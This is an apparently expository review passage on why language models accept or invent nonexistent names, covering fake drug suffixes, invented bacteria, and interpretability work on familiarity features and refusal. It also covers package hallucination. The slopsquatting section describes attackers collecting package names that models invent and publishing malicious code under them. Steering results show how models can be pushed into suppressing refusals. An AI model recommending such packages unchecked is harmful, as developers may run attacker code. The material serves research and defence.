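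OLMo's training text is public, so the team could also count how often each drug appears in it. In the multiple-choice task, rarer drugs tended to have higher affix scores (a correlation of −0.21 with frequency) and lower holistic scores (0.17). Both correlations are weak, but they have the signs one would expect if a model falls back on the convention for names it has seldom seen.

Relying on the suffix can lead to errors about real drugs. Antazoline had an affix score of 2.27 in OLMo. A score above 1 means that fake names with the same ending raised the probability more than the real name did. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but when asked whether it treats allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo described it as a drug that constricts blood vessels, like the similarly named naphazoline, and recommended antihistamines instead.

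### Tracing the suffix through the network

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where the suffix has its effect. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The researchers ran the model on a wholly invented name but replaced one activation with the matching activation from a run on a name with a real suffix. If the probability of the suffix's definition rises, that activation helps cause the answer.

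The patching experiment used 168 cases covering 56 suffixes. In both OLMo and Qwen, patching had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. The models seem to incorporate the suffix into their representation of the drug early on, and later use the result to choose an answer. Patching in activations from a name with a real stem and an invented suffix had a much smaller effect.

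The patching results also support the scores. For drugs with a high affix score, activations from a fake name with the right suffix had nearly the same effect as activations from the real name. For drugs with a high holistic score, activations from the real name had a clearly larger effect.

The team then trained a single direction in OLMo's activations that could switch acceptance on and off. Pushing the layer 8 activations one way along it made the model reject 84% of the fakes it had strongly accepted, and pushing them the other way made it accept 76% of the fakes it had strongly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. Mo and colleagues interpret the trained direction as representing how much the model relies on suffixes. That may be too specific, because they trained it on pairs of fakes with the same suffix, one accepted and one rejected. It could equally be a general signal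 of whether a name is familiar, which other researchers have looked for inside models.

In versions of OLMo released from different points in training, the suffix effect appeared before robust knowledge of individual drugs. This result, from one 7-billion-parameter model, fits the theory that models learn naming rules faster than facts about rare names.

### Facts borrowed from real drugs

Two annotators, one with a medical background, checked every claim in 70 responses that treated a fake drug as real. They traced every claim to a real drug in 22 responses. Another 33 mixed traceable claims with fabricated ones, and the other 15 had no claims they could trace. In total, 55 responses (79%) included claims about real drugs, commonly because they treated the fake drug as another name for a real one. A reader who checks the mechanism or side effects in such a response may find that they accurately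 describe a different drug.

The wording of the answers gave little warning that a drug was fake. Gemini 3 Flash expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of the answers that accepted a fake drug, compared with 5.0% of its answers about real ones. OLMo hedged about equally often in both cases, at 27% and 28%. Similarly, Dasu and colleagues found that 66% of hallucinated answers to impossible programming requests gave complete code or claims without any caveat.

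Asking models to explain their choices doesn't reliably show that they relied on the suffix either. Mo and colleagues gave three models 70 made-up names with real suffixes and asked for explanations. Meditron3 chose the definition that matched the suffix for 42 names but mentioned the suffix in only two of those explanations. Qwen chose it for 41 and mentioned the suffix in eight. OLMo mentioned the suffix more often, in 12 of 26 explanations.

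### Bacteria, festivals and packages

Species names also have a strict form, a capitalised genus followed by a lowercase epithet. In *Genome Biology*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested 57 models on 200 invented bacterial names, 50 in each of four classes:

- two English words, such as "Amber Field"
- two Latin-looking words, such as "Solispira lumina"
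- a real genus with an invented epithet, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- an invented genus with a real epithet, such as "Temporibacter coli"

Each model had to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if it did not recognise the name. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. Across 11,399 responses, the hallucination rate was 33.6%, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The rate depends heavily on whether "limited" counts, which is a fairly mild mistake. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a web page by Münch, Safaei and colleagues about the same experiment, also gives the rate for moderate and extensive ratings alone, which ranges from at most 0.5% for the best models to about 65% for the worst.

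The 33.6% figure pools all four classes, so it measures how often models accept fake species overall, not the effect of a Latin form. More realistic names did not necessarily fool more models. A real genus gives a model true facts to draw on, but a model with detailed information about the genus might also detect an epithet that does not belong.

Jung and Gonen provide more direct evidence about form with PhantomBench, their collection of 62,411 nonexistent terms and entities, such as festivals, diseases and legal phrases. For each name, they measured the share of responses from seven open models that treated it as real. That share was slightly higher for names that were more probable as text (a rank correlation of 0.19) or closer to the real name they came from (0.21). Both correlations had the same sign in all seven models. The correlations may understate the importance of form, because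 every name in the collection consists of familiar parts and there are no names like dimiglimto for comparison.

Dasu and colleagues' benchmark appears to show a much larger effect. The team gave 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models wrote code for nonexistent npm packages 94% of the time, but accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. However, the two kinds of request differ in more than the form of the name. A model can replace a misspelling with the real name, which the benchmark counts as a correct response, but a fictional package has no obvious correction.

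Larger models did not improve equally on all requests:

| Kind of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible task | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible nonexistent entity | 88% | 61% |
| of which npm and Rust packages | 100% | 85% |

A model can deduce from a known theorem that a task is impossible, but it can't deduce that nobody has published a certain package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages. For one of them, it gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

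The rates also varied by ecosystem, from 94% for npm to 33% for Java, with Rust at 87% and Python and Go both at 63%. One possible reason is that npm is huge and its naming conventions are loose, so almost any sensible name could exist there. The benchmark doesn't test this, and the requests also vary between languages in other ways.

### Recognising fakes or doubting everything

A model can score well on fake names by doubting every name, so these studies need real names as controls. Dasu and colleagues made small edits to some of their impossible requests to produce 91 possible ones, for example by replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. In 1,547 attempts at these requests, models wrongly refused only once, so general caution does not explain even the best scores in that study.

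Caution explains more of the results in other experiments. GPT-5-nano, which did best on fake bacteria, also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. Of the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full collection, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B rejected the most fake concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

They also compared fakes with rare real concepts, which occur at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on fakes correlated strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Models seem to respond to whether a name is unfamiliar, and to have little basis for telling a fake from a real name they have hardly seen. Jung and Gonen see this as a reason to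 test models with fake names in place of rare ones. For the same reason, training a model to reject fakes more often could make it reject obscure real names more often.

### Accepting a name and producing one

The main objection to all these experiments is that a user who asks what dimicillin treats has already implied that it exists. A model may accept this to be helpful, even if it would never have invented the name itself. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, raises the same problem for fabricated experts and claims, and leaves a direct test to future work.

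The wording of the question has a large effect. Jung and Gonen's six main models treated fakes as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether the thing exists, but in 33.4% when asked what it means. For technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate rose from 6% to 42%. In these cases the model often has enough information to doubt the name but uses it only when asked whether the thing exists. Dasu and colleagues similarly found a rate of 64% for requests worded as internal documentation work and 43% for those worded as a learner's question, though each request appeared in only one wording. Adding an "NA" option to the bacteria prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's rate only from 98% to 97.5%, but a longer prompt with detailed criteria lowered it to 74%. These percentages don't estimate how often a model invents names unprompted.

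However, going along with the user cannot easily explain the suffix effect, because models accept dimicillin more often than dimiglimto in the same question with the same presupposition. The naming convention therefore affects whether a model treats a name as real. There is less evidence on whether it has the same effect on the names a model writes.

The closest link comes from Dasu and colleagues' controls, which were requests with no planted fake name. About 5% of the responses still counted as hallucinations, mostly because the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. Across the 17 models, the rate on controls correlated at 0.64 with the rate on impossible requests, and Dasu and colleagues conclude that their benchmark measures a general disposition to fabricate. But the correlation depends on the six worst models, which hallucinated on at least 66% of impossible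 requests and on 4% to 16% of controls. Ten of the other eleven hallucinated on at most 2% of controls, although their rates on impossible requests ran from 27% to 58%. The eleventh, MiniMax-M3, had a rate of 9% on controls, but this is weak evidence of invention because the model used up its output budget before answering 8 of the 91 controls, and the study counts empty answers as hallucinations. A weak model is therefore likely to do badly at both, but among the better models, the rate of accepting planted names is a poor guide to how often they invent something unprompted.

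Kalai and colleagues' inequality implies that a base model that cannot tell valid names from invalid ones must also generate invalid ones. However, the inequality classifies names by the probability the model gives them, rather than by its answers to questions. Jung and Gonen's correlation of 0.19 means that models are slightly more likely to accept names with a higher probability of being generated, but it is too weak to predict acceptance from probability, or the reverse.

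Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that had correctly rejected a fake concept and found that 11 made other claims that were false or described things that do not exist. Mistral 7B, for example, said that a fictional "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. In Mo and colleagues' study, OLMo answered a question about seliciclib, a real drug, by citing trials called "MONAY" and "MONALISA". These look like garbled versions of MONALEESA, the name of the trials for ribociclib, another drug ending in "-ciclib". Nobody had planted those trial names, and the model seems to have produced them because of the drug's suffix.

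One example can't establish a cause. A stronger test, which none of these four studies ran, would train otherwise identical models on text with and without a naming convention, ask both for names without suggesting any, and count how many of the invented names follow the convention.

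## How a model tells known names from unknown ones

Mo and colleagues found a direction in OLMo's activations that made the model accept or reject fake drugs, and it may represent familiarity in general rather than suffixes. Other researchers have looked directly for a familiarity signal and found one in several models, by comparing each model's activations on names it can and cannot recall facts about. It is less clear how much those models rely on the signal when they answer or refuse, or whether a fake name made of familiar parts can trigger it.

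### Features and steering

The numbers in an activation (2,304 of them in Google's Gemma 2 2B) are usually hard to interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Researchers call each direction $d_j$ a *feature*, and $a_j$ measures how active it is. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features, so nearly all the $a_j$ are zero for any one token. People then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

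To *steer* a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha d_j$. If this makes the model refuse, the direction can cause refusals. This doesn't show that the model normally refuses for that reason, because $\alpha$ may push the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

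Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong, so a real entity could count as unknown.

They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, for instance, would score 0.75. To find signals that work for any kind of entity, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds and picked the top ones. The best were in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

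When the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown entities, amplifying the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while amplifying the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but amplifying the known-entity feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

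The features also affected how the model recalls facts. Some components in later layers, called attention heads, copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to known names too, so the feature may interfere with recall as well as prompt a refusal.

### The default refusal in Claude

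Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested the maps by changing features in the original model.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says that it can't find a record of such a person. According to the map, this happens in three steps:

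1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. The tokens of the name, along with a feature for first names in general, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

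If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The default appears to come from post-training. When the team gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the requested fact. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project. Asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features.

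The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes answers with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
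| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

The third result was unexpected because the "unknown name" features are supposed to promote refusal. The team also had to change features by large amounts relative to their natural values, and concluded that the map captures only part of the mechanism. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

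The Karpathy answer is a false attribution rather than an invented name, because the title belongs to a real paper. But the features explain only why Claude answered instead of refusing. A model that got past the default refusal in the same way could just as well make up a title.

### Familiarity in newer models

A similar signal exists in more recent models, but many of them don't refuse when it is low. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families: Gemma 4, Qwen3 and the Polish Bielik and PLLuM. The questions covered 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented names that follow the rules of Polish word formation. Brzezinka trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations just before the answer begins. (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used such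 probes to flag fabricated names in models with up to 70 billion parameters.)

In the largest model of each family, the probe gave a real name a higher score than an invented one 86% to 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers given only the spelling of the name reached 79% at best. Yet the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about invented names. Gemma 4 12B refused selectively, declining 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities.

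Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 12B along a single direction for familiarity, using questions about athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often reduced the output to gibberish.

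A model can recognise a person's name and still get a fact about them wrong, as in the Karpathy case. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier paper by Brzezinka, found that a different measure of activations could identify "Roman Lewandowicz" as an unknown name, but could not show whether the model was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a fabricated world championship.

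### How much models use the signal

The main reason to doubt the steering results is that steering changes the model's activations so much. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced Ferrando and colleagues' result on Gemma 2 2B, raising abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range at the last token of the name, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting the feature at the same token to the extreme value that steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

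A similar check on the known-entity feature used a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The activation at the last token therefore carries useful information that this feature alone does not.

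A broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities, did better. Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the values along this direction. The table shows how much of the natural difference in abstention each swap accounted for:

| Swap | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Give a known entity the value of an unknown one | 89% | 27% |
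| Give an unknown entity the value of a known one | 7% | 61% |

So natural values can matter, but the two models differ greatly. The second row is the relevant one for invented names because it shows what happens when an unknown name looks familiar inside the model. In that case, Gemma loses much of its extra caution while Llama loses hardly any, possibly because other parts of Llama carry the same information and make up for the change.

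Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found a gap between detecting fake names and refusing to answer about them. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe perfectly separated 50 fake entities from 50 real ones, but when the team asked the model about 100 fakes, it made up answers about roughly 70% of them. Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. This feature was different from Ferrando and colleagues', so the two results don't contradict each other, but a feature can evidently detect unknown names without controlling refusals. The probe's perfect score is less impressive because the 50 fakes in that test had obviously invented names such as "Norlandia".

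Refusal may not be the default in every model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models and found that components in earlier layers tended to push towards answering, while later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average, the models still favoured an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions. Even strengthening the later components by a factor of 1,000 hardly helped. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, so they did not specifically test unfamiliar names. But the result fits the three families in Brzezinka's study that never refused. In Claude, too, the response depended on competing features for answering and refusing.

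### Familiar parts in an unknown name

These findings suggest a *partial-familiarity hypothesis*. A fake name that follows a convention usually contains familiar parts, such as a real npm scope, a drug suffix or a well-known author. If those parts activate the model's familiarity signal, they may suppress a refusal even though the model has never seen the whole name. The model would then answer, using the convention to produce a plausible name or details.

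Researchers have suppressed refusals by changing the familiarity signal, although mostly with unnaturally large changes. In the Karpathy case, Lindsey and colleagues showed that recognising an author can suppress a refusal even when the model doesn't know the author's papers, but this is one example in one model. The familiar parts of a fake name may have the same effect, but that is an inference from the author example.

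Some evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis that partial familiarity causes errors. Every word in "20 Angry Men" is familiar, and the title is close to a famous one, yet it activated the unknown-entity feature. "Michael" is one of the most familiar first names, but in Claude it helped activate the "unknown name" features. If partial familiarity does cause errors, the effect probably depends on parts that are closely tied to real things of the same kind, as "-cillin" is to antibiotics.

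The behavioural evidence is mixed. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B refused 40% of questions about obvious fakes such as "Karvistan" but only 13% of those about more conventional ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". However, there were only 30 questions of each type, and they asked for different kinds of facts. Jung and Gonen found that SaulLM, a version of Mistral 7B specialised in law, treated fake legal terms as real in 90% of responses, compared with 64% for the original model. Legal training should make the parts of such terms more familiar, but it may also have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Medical training raised the rate from 67% to 76% in another version of Mistral but lowered it from 90% to 47% in a version of Gemma 3.

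Brzezinka's probe did better than spelling alone, which suggests that models recognise more than the form of a name. But the study did not control for how common the parts of each name were, so the probe might have detected unusual surnames rather than unknown people.

### Separating the parts from the whole

One way to control for the parts is to recombine them. Swapping the suffixes of the real drugs ampicillin and seliciclib gives "ampiciclib" and "selicillin", which would serve as fakes if a search confirmed that neither exists. Let *r* be the strength of the familiarity signal at the end of a name, and calculate

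$$D=r(\text{ampicillin})+r(\text{seliciclib})-r(\text{ampiciclib})-r(\text{selicillin})$$

Each part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the signal only adds up the familiarity of the parts, which is 5 for "ampi-", 4 for "-cillin", 1 for "seli-" and 2 for "-ciclib". Then *D* = 9 + 3 − 7 − 5 = 0. If *D* is reliably above zero over many such pairs, the model recognises whole names to some extent. Mo and colleagues' holistic score applies the same idea to the answer instead of the familiarity signal.

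A positive *D* would not rule out partial familiarity, because the recombined names might still be much more familiar to the model than a wholly invented name such as "dimiglimto". Researchers could test whether that matters with Che and Li's swap, running the model on "ampiciclib" but replacing its familiarity signal with the value from "dimiglimto". If refusals rose, the familiar parts of the name would have been suppressing them.

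This would explain why models accept fake names, but not why they write them. A signal at a name's last token comes too late to stop the model from writing that name. Familiarity could encourage an invented name only through something already in the text, such as Karpathy's name in the question about him. To test this, researchers could train a model on many mentions of a fictional author without ever giving a paper title, then ask it for a paper by that author and for one by a fictional author it has never seen. If it makes up more titles for the familiar author, familiarity alone can lead to invented names.

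## Software packages and functions that do not exist

Most of the experiments described so far put a fake name into the question. In software, researchers can also count the names that models invent unprompted, because a program can look up each name in a registry. They have done this for millions of package names. They know less about invented functions and options, because no single registry lists the real ones.

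### Packages, modules and commands

A *package* is a bundle of code published on a registry such as PyPI or npm. A Python programmer installs one with a command such as `pip install beautifulsoup4`. The package contains *modules*, which a program loads with an import statement such as `import bs4`. The package and module names can differ, as they do here, and a package may also add a terminal command with a third name.

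Only the package name is unique. As Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) explain in *We Have a Package for You!*, two packages can contain modules with the same name, so an import statement doesn't reliably show which package a program needs. A model that writes `import bs4` has written correct code. But if a model turns a module name into an install command, it may name a package that does not exist, or one that a stranger published. (The developer of Beautiful Soup has registered `bs4` as a package too, so this particular mistake is harmless.)

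### Slopsquatting

*Slopsquatting* means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the names of suggested packages that don't exist, and publishes malicious code under some of them. When a model later suggests one of these packages to a developer, the install command works and the attacker's code can run during installation. Publishing is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

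The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people do install such packages. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a terminal command called `huggingface-cli`, which came with the package `huggingface_hub`. Models gave the command's name as the package's name, so Lanyado published a test package under that name. Spracklen and colleagues report that people downloaded it and that other projects came to depend on it. Defenders can also publish packages under invented names. *Importing Phantoms* describes a harmless placeholder called `arangodb` on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, with a note in its description that anyone who installs it should have checked ChatGPT's code.

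### Invented packages in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large count of nonexistent packages in model-generated code. They tested 16 models, 14 of them in both Python and JavaScript, and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the requests were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Because install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, the team also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones would help with the original request.

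The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not on PyPI or npm. These included 205,474 distinct names. Counting every mention, the average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for three OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In earlier tests, Lanyado found rates above 20% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four to six times as high as in this study, so these figures depend heavily on what researchers ask.

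Few of the invented names came from packages that once existed. Of the 12,871 packages that were available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but later removed, only 133 appeared among the invented names. Of the distinct invented Python names, 8.7% matched real npm packages. Some models probably confused Python with JavaScript, but npm has millions of packages, so some of these matches may be coincidences. All 16 models invented more Python packages when the request concerned something that had become popular in the past year. This fits the missing-mass theory, because training text contains fewer mentions of newer packages.

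Most of the inventions were not misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues measured how many single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions separate each invented Python name from the nearest real one:

| Edits to the nearest real name | Share of distinct invented names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

### Repetition and sampling

The team then reran 500 requests that had led to an invented package, ten times each. The same invented package reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the requests and in none for 39%.

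This split helps explain why common sampling settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens didn't help. *Top-k* keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens, *top-p* keeps the likeliest tokens up to a total probability of *p*, and *min-p* drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top one's. These settings slightly raised the rate of invention, by 1.16% on average, though one might expect invented names to come from unlikely tokens.

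Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that leads to an invented name and 0.3 to one that leads to a real name. The remaining 0.2 is spread over unlikely tokens and split evenly between real and invented names. If the model samples from all of these tokens, it invents a name 60% of the time. A setting that removes the unlikely tokens raises this to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, because the most likely token leads to an invented name.

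Temperature may also be part of the explanation. In the main experiment, the models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, so they picked the top token nearly every time. If the later tests kept that setting, the limits had almost nothing to remove, and the setting itself caused some of the repetition. High temperatures do cause more inventions. At a temperature of 2, the maximum for OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the packages it named.

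### Models judging their own inventions

Models could often recognise an invented name when asked about it directly. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output. CodeLlama labelled most names valid, whether real or invented.

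GPT-4 Turbo did best at judging its own names, with precision and recall of 0.89. It would still be a poor filter, because most of the packages it names are real. About 36 of every 1,000 are invented. If it misjudged 11% of both real and invented names, it would flag 32 of the invented ones along with about 106 real ones, so about three out of four warnings would be false. When the team had models check and regenerate their own answers, the share of invented names fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek but only from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama. Retrieval and fine-tuning reduced it further.

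### Newer models and the names they share

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Aleksandr Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Many people still quote its early versions, which reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaces those figures:

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of answers |
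|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of requests, and an answer without packages cannot contain an invented one.

The early versions had counted correct import statements as inventions. The module in `import bs4` comes from a package called `beautifulsoup4`, so checking for a package called `bs4` would test the wrong name. The new version looks up each imported module in a table of about 1,157 modules and the packages they come from. If the package exists, the module's name no longer counts as invented, unless a model also used that name in an install command. This was the largest correction for every model and removed 26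 names from the list that all five shared. Rarer modules are missing from the table, so the new rates may still be slightly too high. Churilov also replaced old lists of packages with live checks of both registries, and counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it before the model produced it.

The new rates are about the same as those of OpenAI's models in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from install and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now does about as well as the closed models. Size may explain more of that improvement than anything specific to open models, because DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and the open models in the 2024 study were far smaller. None of the five models had access to a package registry or a search tool.

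All five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were less than 5% of the distinct invented names but accounted for about 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. The two findings are compatible because a few names can recur across all models while most come from only one.

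Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from the name of a real package. This suggests that widely shared invented names resemble real ones more often than typical invented names do. However, PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, so a short, plausible name will often be close to a real one by chance. For this reason, Churilov stopped counting names within two edits, a threshold that 81 of the 104 met.

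Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. One is shared training text. If tutorials call a package by its module name or a nickname, every model trained on them can learn the same wrong name. The other is that models extend a naming convention too far. For example, code written with the web framework Ember imports modules with names like `@ember/service`. These look like the names of npm packages, and models write install commands for them, but Ember ships all of these modules inside its main package.

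The Ember example fits the first cause equally well, because `@ember/service` is common in real code and a model could have copied it. A better example of the second cause is the invented package `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which Claude Haiku 4.5 imported in the same answer as the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Both names combine "exporter", a type of data, and a destination or format.

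### Do people register the invented names?

The list of shared names was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. The other invented names had never appeared anywhere, so Churilov could compare the two groups to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The main test compared published names with similar unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points due to publication. But the result doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe, because the study was small and could reliably detect only a rise as large as 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may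 have seen the list, since the archive that held it had only 20 downloads.

Churilov found that most invented names stay unregistered for at least six months. Of the 25 registrations, one contained malware, and one was a placeholder whose owner said it reserved the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, so their purpose is unknown.

Attackers cannot register every invented name. For example, outsiders cannot publish in the `@ember` scope, and PyPI bans some names and treats certain spellings as equivalent. PyPI's security team found that 41 names on the earlier list were open to registration under its rules, and the security company Socket found 12 open names on npm.

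The models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had removed. These packages once existed, so their names aren't invented. The names may have entered the training text while the packages were available, or attackers and models may have independently produced the same plausible names.

### Differences between languages

The studies disagree about which language is worst, and they count different things:

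| Study | What the rate counts | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Packages named | 15.8% | 21.3% | – |
| *Importing Phantoms* | Answers with an invented package | 23.1% | 14.7% | 24.7% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Packages mentioned | 4.4–6.0% | 1.7–2.9% | – |

*Importing Phantoms* suggests that JavaScript does better because npm is so large, which makes a made-up name more likely to match a real package. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are more varied, which gives models more ways to get a name wrong. Neither explains why JavaScript did worse in the 2024 study, when npm was already much larger than PyPI.

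If npm's size does lower the rate, that doesn't mean models know JavaScript packages better. A made-up name that happens to exist passes the check, but the programmer gets unrelated code. Dasu and colleagues describe a case on PyPI in which a model recommended `pywfm`, a machine-learning tool from 2015, for reading files from an oscilloscope.

*Importing Phantoms* also tested the same models on requests that named a nonexistent package and requests that did not. Models produced code with a nonexistent package nearly twice as often when the request named one, though the study included relatively few such requests.

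### Rust

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports much higher rates for Rust, whose packages are called crates. Across six models, 22.23% of the crates mentioned in generated code did not exist, ranging from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. Neither a model's size nor its temperature made a significant difference. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder invented 20.4% of the crates it mentioned, almost the same share as the 32-billion-parameter version.

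These rates aren't comparable with those for PyPI and npm. The team found that 45% of the names counted as invented were real Rust modules that its method mistook for crates. Without them, the rate would be roughly 12%. The team treats these cases as mistakes by the models, but many may be correct code. A Rust program can declare `use std::thread` once and then write `thread::spawn`. Unless the checker accounts for the declaration, it will look for a crate called "thread".

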